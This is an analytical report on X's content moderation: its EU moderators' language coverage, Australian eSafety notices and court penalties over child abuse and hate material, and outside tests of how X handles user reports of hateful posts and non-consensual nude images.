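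For April to September 2024, X published separate tables of its moderators' primary and secondary languages. It listed 67 people with French as their primary language and 74 with French as a secondary one, and noted that the two sets of numbers are "not separate or distinct". X could have had 141 moderators who read French, or 74 if the secondary figure already includes the primary one. A total of 74 is more likely, because in every language that appears in both tables the secondary figure is at least as high as the primary one.

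If so, at most 216 of the 1,275 moderators, or 17 percent, could work in an official EU language other than English. If X meant the two tables to be added together, the maximum is 374, or 29 percent.

| Language | Primary, April 2024 | Primary, September 2024 | Secondary, September 2024 | Logged-in users, April 2024 report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| English | 1,535 | 1,117 | not listed | Ireland, 1.4 million |
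| German | 59 | 69 | 71 | Germany, 10.0 million |
| French | 52 | 67 | 74 | France, 12.1 million |
| Spanish | 29 | 15 | 41 | Spain, 9.8 million |
| Portuguese | 16 | 5 | 22 | Portugal, 1.6 million |
| Italian | 2 | 1 | 2 | Italy, 4.9 million |
| Bulgarian | 2 | 1 | 1 | Bulgaria, 0.4 million |
| Polish | 1 | 0 | 1 | Poland, 7.1 million |
| Latvian | 1 | 0 | 1 | Latvia, 0.3 million |
| Dutch | 0 | 0 | 0 | Netherlands, 4.3 million |

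Logged-in users are the safest basis for comparison. X counted some visitors in more than one country, so its country totals, which include logged-out visitors, add up to 109 million, while its figure for the whole EU is 66 million.

The number of users does not explain these differences. Polish and Latvian each had one moderator, although Poland had 24 times as many users as Latvia. Moderators who read Spanish or Portuguese probably also cover Latin America, so their numbers overstate how many X has for Spain and Portugal.

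In April 2024, 14 EU countries had no moderator listed with one of their official languages as a primary language. Those countries had 13.7 million logged-in users, about a fifth of X's EU total. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, which averages several reports from 2023 and 2024, estimates that about 16 million EU users had no moderator for their national language.

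These users do not necessarily post in their national language. The same study found that the languages X did not cover made up an average of 31 percent of tweets in the countries where they are official. English-speaking moderators can therefore read much of what people post in the Netherlands, for example, but they are less useful when a threat is in Dutch.

By September, X had added one secondary reader each for Croatian, Greek and Irish. Twelve of the EU's 24 official languages then had at least one reader. Those without any included Dutch, Swedish, Romanian and Czech. The tables no longer listed Arabic, which had 27 people in April. Since X presents these as tables of EU languages, it may have moved the Arabic speakers into the English row rather than dismissed them.

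### Reviewing posts in unlisted languages

X's moderators made decisions in languages that none of them was listed as reading. X's accuracy figures for April to September 2024 show that people applied restricted reach labels for hateful conduct in all 21 languages listed, including nine that appear in neither staff table: Czech, Danish, Dutch, Finnish, Hungarian, Romanian, Slovak, Slovenian and Swedish.

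The most likely explanation is that the moderators used machine translation, as many did at Twitter in 2022. X may also have misidentified the language of some posts, and some moderators may read a language without reaching the "professional proficiency" that X requires for its tables. Machine translation has improved since 2022 and is often good enough to show that a post threatens somebody. It is less reliable for slang, irony and new slurs, which are common in the posts that X sends to people because its software can't classify them with confidence.

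Difficult cases may get better treatment. X wrote that moderators can pass a report to specialists who have extra training "and/or" expertise in the language concerned. Since a specialist may have only the extra training, it is unclear whether a Dutch case ever reaches someone who reads Dutch.

### Does X hire for the languages in its reports?

X defends its hiring by saying that it recruits for the languages most common in the reports its moderators review. This makes sense in principle, because a country where few people report anything needs fewer reviewers.

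X doesn't publish ordinary user reports by language, but it does publish notices of illegal content by country.

| Country | Notices, October 2023 to March 2024 | Notices per 1,000 logged-in users | Moderators with the main language as primary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Germany | 83,539 | 8.4 | 59 |
| France | 50,730 | 4.2 | 52 |
| Spain | 24,437 | 2.5 | 29 |
| Ireland | 3,365 | 2.3 | 1,535 |
| Denmark | 1,672 | 2.2 | 0 |
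| Czechia | 2,283 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 7,860 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Italy | 7,805 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Poland | 9,312 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Bulgaria | 444 | 1.1 | 2 |

These figures support X's defence for the largest languages but not for the next group. X had one German-language moderator for about every 1,400 notices from Germany. At that rate it would have had six or seven moderators for Polish and five or six each for Dutch and Italian. Bulgarian was comparatively well staffed, with two moderators for 444 notices. X's staffing may fit its ordinary reports better, since those are a different and larger group, but X would have to publish the number of those reports by language to show this.

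A more basic objection is that hiring moderators based on report numbers can be circular. If nobody competent reads Polish reports, Polish users may stop sending them, and X would then conclude that it needs few moderators who read Polish. The table offers some support for this, because Germans sent over six times as many notices per user as Poles. However, users in Ireland, whose language nearly every moderator speaks, sent only slightly more notices per user than users in Denmark and Czechia, whose languages had no moderators. Germany also had its own law on removing illegal posts for several years before the DSA, so Germans may have been more used to reporting them.

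The next report doesn't show that users in neglected languages stopped reporting content either. Daily notices fell by 12 percent in Poland and 21 percent in the Netherlands, but by 26 percent in Germany. This is weak evidence, because X assigned about twice as many notices as before to the "EU" instead of to a country, and six months may be too short for people to give up.

X also responded to formal notices from these countries. Between April and September 2024, its median handling time for notices of illegal or harmful speech was 2.0 hours in Poland, 2.2 in Italy and 2.8 in the Netherlands, compared with 1.1 in Germany and 5.6 in France. When people closed these notices, they took action on 36 percent of those from Poland, 38 percent from Italy and 39 percent from the Netherlands. They took action on 54 percent from Germany but only 27 percent from France, although X had far more moderators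 for French than for Polish, Italian or Dutch.

X can fairly cite these figures against the claim that it ignores people who write in smaller languages. The figures don't show that X understands what those people write, because a moderator who misreads a post can close the notice just as quickly, and users in different countries may report different kinds of post. The circularity objection is plausible for ordinary reports, but X's DSA figures don't establish it.

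### Comparisons with other platforms

Rankings of platforms by moderators per user mostly compare figures that were counted differently. Social Media Today points out that TikTok reported 6,287 people dedicated to moderating content in the EU, while it is less clear how many of X's or Meta's moderators work on the EU. X's user total also includes logged-out visitors. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) notes that in the first round of DSA reports, some platforms covered all 24 official EU languages and others only a selection.

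The language counts have problems too. According to INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, Meta's figures cover both Facebook and Instagram, and some of the languages Meta lists are widely used outside the EU. YouTube has a separate category of 5,747 people who review material that requires no language skills, such as adult pictures. X has no such category, so its English row may include many people who rarely need to read a post, which would make the team's work look more English than it is.

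It is fairer to compare how each platform divides its own staff among languages spoken mainly in Europe, because differences in overall size then matter less. The figures for X below are its secondary counts for September 2024. The others come from INACH and describe around late 2024.

| Language | Meta | TikTok | YouTube | X |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| German | 470 | 532 | 250 | 71 |
| Italian | 427 | 290 | 175 | 2 |
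| Polish | 112 | 146 | 230 | 1 |
| Dutch | 154 | 99 | 53 | 0 |
| Romanian | 74 | 99 | 56 | 0 |
| Swedish | 78 | 72 | 29 | 0 |

X had 71 moderators for German and one for Polish, although it had only twice as many logged-in users in Germany as in Poland. Meta and TikTok had about four moderators for German for each one for Polish, and YouTube had almost as many for Polish as for German. X could reasonably employ fewer moderators than larger platforms, but its size doesn't explain why such a small share of its moderators covered the smaller languages.

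The imbalance extends beyond Europe. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* finds that, relative to the amount of content in each language, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic together averaged 7.5 percent as many moderators as English on X, but 55 percent on YouTube. X's English count includes people whose work needs little reading, which probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

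### How many moderators would be enough?

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much protection a given number of moderators can provide. They had native speakers label a sample of 540,000 tweets from the 375 million public tweets posted on 21 September 2022. In their simulation, software ranked tweets by how hateful they seemed and how much engagement they had attracted in ten minutes, and human reviewers worked down the list.

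With the numbers of moderators that X reported in 2023, this arrangement prevented an average of 24.5 percent of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. It gave meaningful protection to users in English, French and German but almost none to those in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. A high level of protection would have required roughly 1,000 moderators for German, more than 12 times the number X had, and at least ten times as many as that for Arabic.

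The simulation may be too pessimistic because it was designed with a more laborious review process than platforms probably use. But it also seems to count every reported moderator as available to review hate speech, although X's team handles many other violations, and the team was 44 percent smaller a year later.

X would still have needed human moderators even with better software. No model that Tonneau and colleagues tested, including the large language model GPT-5.1, could find most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. The models were much better at ranking tweets, placing about half of the hateful ones among the 3.2 percent with the highest scores. These results are a good reason to use software to choose what people read, but not to let it decide alone, although newer models may do better.

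The study estimated that preventing 80 percent of the exposure to hate in German would cost about $21 million a year, assuming a wage of $20 an hour. For English the cost was 1.3 percent of the company's global revenue, and for all eight languages it was 7.9 percent. The researchers call this financially feasible because the German and English costs are far below the maximum fines under German and British law. That test is generous, since regulators rarely impose the maximum and a company will weigh the cost against the fine it expects. But a handful of Polish, Dutch and Italian moderators would cost very little by comparison, so expense is a poor reason for X to have only three people across those languages.

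## Detection of child abuse, terrorist and hateful material after the cuts

X told Australia's eSafety Commissioner that its number of safety engineers had fallen from 279 to 55. It also said that the share of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) it found proactively had fallen from 90 to 75 percent in the three months after Musk's takeover. X's EU reports give the number of people who moderate posts, but not the number of engineers who maintain the software, and they don't show whether the software found less after the staff cuts.

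The regulator, usually called eSafety, sent the company three legal notices.

| Notice | Subject | The company's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Child sexual exploitation | Incomplete, with some answers blank | Court penalty of A$650,000 in May 2026 |
| June 2023 | Online hate | Incomplete at the deadline, with more supplied later | Formal notification of non-compliance |
| March 2024 | Terrorist and violent extremist material | Challenged the notice before a tribunal | eSafety published its report without X's answers |

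eSafety does not verify the answers it receives, but companies have a legal duty to answer truthfully.

### Twitter's tools against child abuse

The first notice, dated 22 February 2023, went to Twitter, Google, TikTok, Twitch and Discord. The Australian Government gave them 35 days to answer and threatened fines of up to A$687,500 a day. eSafety asked about the period from 24 January 2022 to 31 January 2023, and wanted some of Twitter's figures split at the takeover. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2023) sets out the answers, including these on automated detection:

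| What Twitter's tools looked for | Public tweets | Direct messages |
|---|---|---|
| Known images | Yes | Yes |
| Known videos | No | No |
| New images and videos | Yes | No |
| Links to known material | Yes | Yes |
| Language that suggests grooming | No | No |
| Language that suggests sexual extortion or the sale of abuse material | Yes | No |

Twitter used PhotoDNA and Safer, a product of the American non-profit Thorn, to detect known images, and said it updated its hash lists daily. It relied on user reports and searches by its own specialists to find known videos. Twitter planned to launch video matching in April 2023, and later told eSafety that the tool was in testing and would be available "imminently". TikTok already matched known videos on the public part of its service, and Google did so on YouTube, but Discord and Twitch did not.

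The staff cuts probably did not cause this gap. About nine months of the period fell before the takeover, and Twitter said it was still developing the technology, not that it had switched anything off. The cuts may still have delayed the technology's launch.

Twitter relied heavily on users to report abuse in direct messages. It told eSafety that software to detect sexual extortion in them would produce false positives and intrude on privacy, and that user reports "still best address" the problem. But users could not report a direct message for child exploitation from within the service and had to find a separate web form.

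Twitter gave weak reasons for not looking for grooming. It said that tweets are short and often not part of a conversation, but that does not justify leaving direct messages unchecked. It also said that few young people used the service, yet in the same answers it reported removing 703,561 underage users. TikTok and Twitch used language analysis to look for grooming, including in direct messages.

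Human moderators still made most of the decisions. They reviewed everything Twitter's tools flagged as new abuse material in public tweets and most of the accounts flagged for suspicious language, although a "small number of high precision signals" led straight to suspension. From April to September 2024, by contrast, software made 96 percent of X's EU suspensions for child exploitation.

### The fall from 90 to 75 percent

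eSafety asked Twitter what proportion of child abuse material it had detected itself, as opposed to learning of it from users or trusted outside experts. Twitter's answer was 90 percent from 24 January to 27 October 2022 and 75 percent from then until 31 January 2023. It could not separate public tweets from direct messages.

Very different changes could produce the same percentages, so a fall of 15 points does not prove that detection had become weaker. In an invented example, Twitter starts with 100 cases a week.

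| Situation | Found proactively | Reported by others | Proactive share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the takeover | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Software finds as much, reports triple | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| Software finds a third as much, reports unchanged | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Software finds more, reports grow even faster | 225 | 75 | 75% |

At about the time the proactive share fell, Twitter began to act automatically on trusted users' reports. This change would lower the share even if Twitter's software found as much as before. Ella Irwin credited the new approach with removing about 44,000 accounts.

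Twitter told eSafety that it had suspended 2,348,712 accounts for child exploitation in 2022, an average of roughly 620,000 over a period as long as the one after the takeover. If all 44,000 removals fell in that period and Twitter counted them as outside reports, they would have lowered the proactive share from 90 to about 84 percent, which would explain less than half of the fall.

The rest could come from worse detection, more reports from ordinary users, or both. The two causes are hard to separate, because users will see and report more abuse if software misses more of it.

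Twitter said it had been improving its detection methods since early 2022 and expected a better rate in February and March 2023. It later told eSafety that the rate had improved, but eSafety's report does not include a new percentage. Suspensions also rose more than fivefold between 2022 and 2023. This makes a collapse in detection unlikely, although better software was not the only reason for the rise.

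### The answers Twitter left blank

eSafety asked for staff numbers in ten categories, before and after the takeover. They included safety engineers, moderators and people who worked specifically on child exploitation. Twitter filled in only one category, its public policy staff in Australia, who had gone from two to none.

Twitter said that more than 3,000 people worked on trust and safety and that the cuts had affected them much less than other staff. When eSafety pressed for the missing numbers, Twitter replied that the categories did not "easily map" to its new structure. The restructuring could explain some difficulty with the later period, but it did not change whom Twitter had employed before October 2022. Later that year, X supplied figures for several of the same categories in its answers on online hate.

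Twitter said it responded to 90 percent of user reports of child exploitation within 24 hours, but it did not give a median response time, which could have been five minutes or 20 hours. TikTok gave a median of 5.2 minutes for public material, and Discord gave a median of 13 hours for direct messages.

Twitter first said that it no longer had live video because it had closed its Periscope app. eSafety pointed out that Twitter was promoting live broadcasts from its own account. Twitter then said that only approved media partners could still broadcast, but it did not say what tools it had used to look for abuse while the feature was open to everyone. After eSafety published its report, X said that its answer had been "inaccurate due to an inadvertent error" and sent a new one.

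Twitter also contradicted its first answer about appeals when pressed for exact numbers. It had said that users appealed against 2 to 4 percent of suspensions for child exploitation, and that fewer than 10 percent of those appeals succeeded. It then reported 446,684 appeals from 238,352 accounts in 2022. The number of accounts was about 10 percent of the year's suspensions, at least two and a half times the appeal rate Twitter first gave. Some of the appeals may have concerned suspensions from earlier years, but Twitter did not offer that explanation.

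Google also failed to answer some questions properly and received a formal warning, but eSafety considered Twitter's failure more serious. In eSafety's *Second set of tech giants falling short in tackling child sexual exploitation*, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant suggested that both companies either did not want the public to see the answers or needed better systems for examining their own operations. Another possible reason for Twitter's failure is that some of the people who knew the answers had left.

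### The penalty and the court rulings

eSafety gave X an infringement notice for A$610,500 in September 2023 and announced it the following month. X did not pay. It went to the Federal Court in November, according to MLex's *Data Privacy & Security*, and eSafety began its own case for a civil penalty in December.

X mainly argued that eSafety had addressed the notice to Twitter, Inc., which ceased to exist when it merged into X Corp on 15 March 2023, two weeks before the answers were due. Justice Michael Wheelahan rejected the argument in October 2024, and the Full Federal Court upheld his decision in July 2025. If X had won, a company could have escaped such a notice by reorganising itself.

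On 21 May 2026 X admitted that it had not answered in the required form. eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice* reports that the court ordered a penalty of A$650,000, which both sides had agreed to. X also had to pay A$100,000 of eSafety's legal costs. Wheelahan said a penalty near the maximum was appropriate so that it would not be "simply a cost of doing business".

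The penalty was nevertheless tiny for a company of X's size. According to IBTimes UK's *The 45-Day Countdown*, the breach lasted from 29 March to 5 May 2023 and carried a maximum penalty of A$687,500. At the daily rate the government had threatened, those 37 days would have cost X up to A$25 million. Information Age's *X to pay $750,000 over Australian child safety failures* cites a Bloomberg figure for X's 2024 revenue equivalent to A$3.63 billion, which means X takes in the A$650,000 penalty in about an hour and a half. Leaving legal costs aside, X paid only A$39,500 more than it would have paid in 2023.

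The case settled whether X had to answer eSafety's questions, not whether its detection worked. Business Standard's *Australian court penalises X Corp $465K for breach of online safety rules* quotes X's lawyer, Perry Herzfeld, who called early 2023 "a period of change and transition for the company". That explanation makes the breach look less deliberate, but it also supports critics' view that the upheaval left Twitter less able to account for its safety work.

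X has continued to resist Australian regulation. In July 2026 it accused the government of seeking unfair information-gathering powers for eSafety as part of tougher enforcement of the country's social media ban for under-16s, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk's X Says Australia Social Media Ban Crackdown Undermines International Law* (2026). X won a separate case in August. The Federal Court ruled that a platform cannot belong to two service categories at once, so only one of two online safety instruments applies to X, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court frees X Corp from second online safety standard* (2026).

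### Staff and tools for dealing with hate

In June 2023 eSafety asked how Twitter enforced its rule against hateful conduct. eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, published in January 2024, summarises the answers, which cover up to the end of May 2023. The answers include the first specific figures on where the company had cut safety staff.

| Staff | Change after the takeover |
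|---|---:|
| Engineers focused on trust and safety, worldwide | −80% (279 to 55) |
| All trust and safety staff, worldwide | −30% |
| All trust and safety staff, Asia-Pacific | −45% |
| Moderators employed directly by the company | −52% |
| Public policy staff, worldwide | −78% |

X wanted to rely more on software but had kept only one in five of the engineers assigned to safety, and this figure damages its case more than any other. Twitter had told eSafety that its employees now worked across several disciplines, so engineers on other teams may have taken over some of the safety work. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with Irwin's claim in December 2022 that the layoffs had not significantly affected safety staff.

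The fall in directly employed moderators sounds dramatic but shows little about reviewing capacity, because almost all of Twitter's moderators were contractors.

The worldwide total doesn't quite match the figures Linda Yaccarino gave US senators. She said the company had 2,849 trust and safety staff in May 2023. If that was the number left after a 30 percent cut, there were about 4,070 at the takeover, roughly 750 more than her figure for May 2022. Either Twitter had expanded the team considerably in the months before Musk arrived, or the two counts covered different jobs.

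Twitter also became slower to respond to user reports of hate. Its median response time rose by 20 percent for tweets and 75 percent for direct messages, where users waited up to 28 hours. If 28 hours was the new median for direct messages, the previous median was 16 hours.

Twitter relied entirely on user reports to find hateful conduct in direct messages, which made the delays in responding to those reports more serious. A threat sent privately would stay in the victim's inbox until the victim reported it and somebody at Twitter responded. For public tweets, Twitter had no tool designed to detect a "pile-on", in which many accounts harass one person at once. Pile-ons are difficult to detect with software that judges tweets one at a time, because each tweet may be mild enough to pass.

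In May 2023, Twitter blocked links to known child abuse material but not links to websites dedicated to harmful content. It did not test whether its recommendation system amplified hateful conduct. It had no full-time staff dedicated to hateful conduct, only broader teams that dealt with it among other things. These answers do not show which of the gaps existed before the takeover.

Twitter had also reinstated 6,103 banned accounts between 25 November 2022 and 31 May 2023, including 194 that it had suspended for hateful conduct. eSafety understood these to be Australian accounts only; media reports put the worldwide total at more than 62,000. Twitter did not scrutinize the reinstated accounts more closely than others. This was a poor use of a smaller team, since an account's past violations are an easy and obvious way to decide which posts moderators should check first.

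Inman Grant said it was "almost inevitable" that a platform would become more toxic if it cut safety staff and let thousands of banned users return. Her prediction is plausible, but eSafety asked about staff, tools and response times and did not measure how much hate people saw.

X failed to comply fully with this notice too. Several of its answers were wrong, irrelevant or seriously incomplete at the deadline, even after two extensions. eSafety treated X's later corrections as a mitigating factor and issued a formal notification of the failure.

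### No answers on terrorist material

In March 2024 eSafety sent notices about terrorist and violent extremist material to Google, Meta, WhatsApp, X, Telegram and Reddit. X asked the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, since replaced by the Administrative Review Tribunal, to review eSafety's decision to send it a notice. As a result, eSafety's 2025 report on the subject contains no answers from X.

eSafety's report contains no information about X's matching or response times comparable to what other companies provided. Google said that YouTube matched only exact copies of known terrorist videos, although tools exist that can recognise altered ones. This is a serious weakness, because Meta counted more than 800 versions of the 2019 Christchurch mosque attack video within days. Telegram compared uploads only with material it had already removed, not with lists from outside organisations. Reddit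 took an average of 1.3 days to respond to user reports.

X was entitled to seek review, so its lack of answers is not evidence that its detection was poor. But the challenge let X avoid a comparison that the other five companies faced. Even Telegram eventually answered, though it missed the deadline by more than five months and received an infringement notice for A$957,780.

X's EU disclosures give little evidence of how well its detection works. They describe how X found the accounts it suspended for affiliation with violent entities, but not how many such accounts it missed. X has also not published a test of how many copies of a known video its software catches.

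### An outside test, and the end of the Thorn contract

In June 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that Twitter's system for matching known child abuse images had failed that spring. They had collected about 100,000 tweets between 12 March and 20 May while investigating the sale of abuse material online. They checked the pictures with PhotoDNA, the same tool Twitter used, and found more than 40 matches with known abuse images that Twitter should have blocked.

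The test is convincing because the pictures were already on a list of confirmed abuse material, so no one had to judge what they meant. Twitter had published them anyway. On 29 March, during the test, Twitter told eSafety that it matched known images in public tweets. That may have been accurate for the period eSafety had asked about, which ended in January, but Twitter did not mention the current problem.

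The researchers could not calculate a miss rate from the number of matches because they could not see the images Twitter had blocked. Twitter might have missed 40 out of 50 or 40 out of 50,000. The researchers also searched where abuse material was likely to appear, so their sample does not measure how common it was across Twitter.

The researchers wrote that they no longer had any contacts in Twitter's trust and safety team and had to approach the company through an intermediary. By 20 May Twitter appeared to have fixed the fault. It could evidently repair its matching once it knew of the problem, but outsiders had to report it.

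Thorn, a supplier X had relied on, told NBC News in June 2025 that it had ended its contract with X because the company had stopped paying its invoices. X said it was moving to its own technology.

Twitter told eSafety in 2023 that Thorn's Safer product helped it match known abuse images and look for new abuse material in public tweets, and also supplied hashes from British, American and Canadian organisations. X had to replace all three functions when the contract ended. It could still use PhotoDNA and get hash lists directly from the organisations that compile them, so the change need not have left a gap. But X has not published results that let outsiders compare its own system with Thorn's.

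In early 2026 Inman Grant warned X that child abuse material was "particularly systemic" on its service and easier to find there than on any other mainstream platform, according to Information Age. The warning came from a regulator that receives complaints about many platforms, and it casts doubt on X's claims of success. It does not show whether Thorn's departure, the earlier staff cuts or something else caused the problem.

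### Did the staff cuts weaken detection?

The best evidence that the cuts weakened detection is their timing. The share of harmful material that Twitter detected proactively fell within three months of the takeover, as the company was dismissing its safety engineers, and its image matching failed soon afterwards.

The cuts could plausibly have caused this. Image matching needs few reviewers, but somebody has to notice if uploads stop reaching the software or a hash list stops updating. A company with 55 safety engineers is likely to take longer to notice than one with 279. The Stanford researchers had difficulty finding anybody to tell, which makes this explanation more credible.

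But besides cutting staff, Twitter also began to act on trusted reports automatically, removed accounts for merely engaging with abuse material, and let banned users return. Any of these changes could have affected its figures even if its software worked as well as before.

Some of the gaps, such as the lack of video matching, probably predate the cuts, and other companies have them too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech’s response to child sexual abuse*, reports that eSafety found significant weaknesses at Apple, Meta, Google and others in detecting sexual extortion and child abuse. A missing tool at X is therefore weak evidence that the cuts weakened detection, unless Twitter had that tool before the cuts.

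X claims that its proactive rate recovered in 2023. Its trust and safety team was still shrinking then, so a recovery would be evidence against the staffing explanation. However, X gave no figure for the recovery, which makes this evidence much weaker.

The cuts are a more likely cause of the slower responses to hate, because people normally have to read those reports. But slower responses do not necessarily mean weaker detection. The reinstated accounts may also have given the smaller team more reports to read.

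The cuts probably made faults last longer, but there is less reason to think that they made Twitter's software worse at finding abuse when it was working properly. X could test both points, because Twitter told eSafety that it tracked what share of accounts it removed proactively and how many times people saw abuse material before it came down. Comparing monthly figures for both since early 2022 with the number of safety engineers would show whether detection worsened as the engineers left and whether it recovered without them.

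## What happens when users report violating posts

When X's software misses a violation, a user's report gives the company another chance to act. Outside tests of how X handles these reports have had very different results. In 2024, X removed all 25 fake nude images that researchers reported for copyright infringement, but none of the 25 they reported as non-consensual nudity. It left up 86 percent of the reported hateful posts in one 2023 test, 98 percent in another, and about 47 percent in an EU-backed exercise in late 2025.

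### How a reporting test works

A tester finds or creates posts that seem to break a rule, reports them through X's forms, waits a fixed time and counts how many are still visible.

Reporting other users' posts is a realistic test, but the tester cannot know whether other people have already reported them without success. A tester who creates the posts can run a proper experiment by posting the same picture from similar accounts and varying only how it is reported. This test is less realistic, since hardly anyone sees the posts.

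Testers who report posts to see whether X removes them have to interpret X's rules. If a tester reports 100 posts and the rules forbid only 80 of them, X would leave up the other 20 even if it handled every report correctly.

The result measures what X does after someone reports violating posts. It doesn't measure the share of violating posts that X's software misses, because the tester has already found the posts.

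### The same nude images, reported through two forms

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best controlled of these tests. The team, based mostly at the University of Michigan, used AI to generate nude pictures of five women who do not exist. They used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that the pictures did not resemble anyone real. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, with hashtags such as "#porn", for a total of 50 posts.

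The researchers reported the posts from five accounts as non-consensual nudity and those from the other five under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law that requires platforms to remove infringing copies promptly after a valid notice. They watched each post for up to 21 days.

X removed all 25 images reported as copyright violations within 25 hours, the fastest in about 13 hours, and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the images reported as nonconsensual nudity and took no action against the accounts that had posted them, although its policy was to permanently suspend the original poster of such an image. X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment for *Twitter Acts Fast on Nonconsensual Nudity*.

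A temporary backlog doesn't explain the difference well. The researchers sent the nudity reports about a week before the copyright reports, so X was dealing with the newer copyright reports while leaving up the images reported for nudity.

However, according to the researchers' comparison, the nudity form required official identification and the copyright form did not. The researchers do not explain what identification they supplied for women who do not exist. If X discarded the nudity reports because the identification was missing or unconvincing, the form's requirements may be partly to blame. But X never told the reporters that identification was a problem, whereas it asked for more information when one of the team's trial copyright reports was too brief.

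The 25 nudity reports may also amount to a sample of only five. If X judged each report independently and removed more than about 11 percent of such posts, the chance of seeing no removals was below 5 percent. But X seemed to handle the copyright reports in batches, removing all the images of one woman within minutes of each other. If it handled the nudity reports the same way, the researchers in effect tested five cases, and a removal rate as high as 45 percent would be hard to rule out.

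In its April 2024 report, X listed 8,940 removals for non-consensual nudity in the EU over about five months, and people decided almost three-quarters of them. The Michigan result therefore can't mean that X ignores every such report, but it is strong evidence that the two forms led to very different treatment.

Qiwei and colleagues attribute the gap to the law behind the copyright form. Their explanation is plausible, especially because the two kinds of report require different decisions. Someone who files a copyright notice has to declare under penalty of perjury that they are entitled to do so, which lets X act without investigating much. X allows consensual adult content, so a reviewer of a nudity report has to decide whether to believe that the woman in the picture objects. Better image classifiers would not help much with this, because the picture doesn't show whether she consented.

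X removed pictures from the copyright group while leaving identical ones in the nudity group online. In trial runs, the researchers also found that reporting one copy did not lead X to remove another, even from the same account. After X decided to remove a picture, automated hash matching could easily have found exact copies, which would have helped a victim. The researchers warn, however, that edited versions can evade hash matching.

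The US Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2026, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Platforms must now remove a non-consensual intimate image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request, or face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. X provides a special form on its *US Take It Down Act* page and promises to meet the deadline, including for AI-generated images.

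Indicator reviewed the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms in the week before enforcement began, but the forms don't show what companies do with the reports. Repeating the Michigan experiment with X's new form would be a good test of the researchers' explanation. If X now removed the images within two days, legal pressure would be the most likely reason.

### Hateful posts in 2023

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2023) collected 300 posts from X, three from each of 100 accounts, that its researchers thought clearly broke X's rules on hateful conduct. They included only posts that two researchers both judged to be violations. They reported the posts on 30 and 31 August 2023 and checked them on 7 September.

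X was still hosting 259 of the 300 posts, or 86 percent. It had also left up 119 of the 140 antisemitic posts, or 85 percent. The remaining posts included one that called Hitler a hero and another that said violence was in Black people's "nature".

Ten of the 100 accounts were no longer active. If all their posts disappeared with them, that would account for 30 of the 41 missing posts, and X or the users who posted them would have removed only the other 11. When the Center could not tell who had removed a post, it counted the post as removed by X, which favoured X.

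The Center for Countering Digital Hate then repeated the exercise during the war between Israel and Hamas. Its *Israel-Gaza crisis* (2023) reported that 98 percent of 200 posts promoting antisemitism, Islamophobia, anti-Palestinian hate or other hate speech were still up after seven days. The Center had reported the posts on 31 October through X's own reporting system (Fortune, 2023).

The rise from 86 to 98 percent does not prove that X's moderation got worse that autumn, because the Center chose different posts each time and the war may have led users to report many more posts.

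#### The choice of posts

The Center found its posts by looking at accounts it already knew to be hateful and at others that X recommended on their profiles. This is a good way to find hateful posts, but it doesn't give a representative sample of what users report. Some of the posts were old, including one from 2 March, almost six months before the test.

Tests of old posts cannot include the ones X removed quickly, so they can understate how often X acts on reports. In an invented example, users report 1,000 hateful posts and X removes 700. A tester then reports the remaining 300 again, and X leaves up 86 percent of them, or 258 posts. The tester would conclude that X ignores most reports, although X removed 742 of the original 1,000 posts.

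This objection limits what can be concluded from the 86 percent figure, but it doesn't excuse X for leaving the posts up. If X had wrongly rejected an earlier report, it should have corrected the mistake when it received another.

The testers' reading of the rules matters more for some posts than others. X's policy at the time prohibited racist slurs, dehumanisation and Nazi symbols, so the post about Black people was an easy case. The sample also included conspiracy theories about Jews and immigration, which a reviewer who read the policy narrowly might have allowed. Two researchers from the same campaign group may interpret the policy in a way that X does not. However, the Center made its list of posts available, so others could check its judgements.

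#### Penalties that leave a post visible

X replied that it either removes violating posts or labels them and restricts their reach, according to Silicon UK's *Watchdog Alleges X/Twitter Failing To Tackle Online Hate*. This is X's best answer to the Center, because the researchers recorded removals, suspensions and locked accounts, but not restricted-reach labels.

Counting only removals and suspensions treats labels as inaction, and could miss many of X's penalties. When people at X penalised hateful conduct in the EU between October 2023 and March 2024, they chose a label about nine times out of ten. X may reserve labels for milder posts than the ones the Center chose. It could settle the question by stating how many of the 259 posts it had labelled.

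Reported posts can also stay up after X locks an account. X told the researchers that it had locked three of the accounts until their owners deleted the reported posts. X had judged these reports correctly, but in the meantime other users could still see the posts, including one that mocked Anne Frank.

Events after publication make it harder to believe that X had already dealt with most of the posts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *After Facing Public Blowback, X Continues Content Moderation Failure* (2023) found that only 98 of the 300 posts were still up on 18 September, five days after the Center published its results, and that 161 had disappeared since the first check. Some users may have deleted their own posts, but the timing suggests that X removed many of them. If so, X either had not examined those posts properly the first time or changed its mind under public pressure.

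X also complained that the Center had briefed journalists without sending it the full report for "a fair review". That is a reasonable complaint about the publicity, but every post had been reported to X two weeks earlier.

In August 2023, Linda Yaccarino called the platform "healthier and safer" than a year before, according to Axios' *Watchdog accuses X again of not moderating hate speech* (2023). The Center's tests can't confirm or refute this because its September report gives no removal rate from before the takeover to compare with the 86 percent.

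### EU and Spanish monitors in 2025 and 2026

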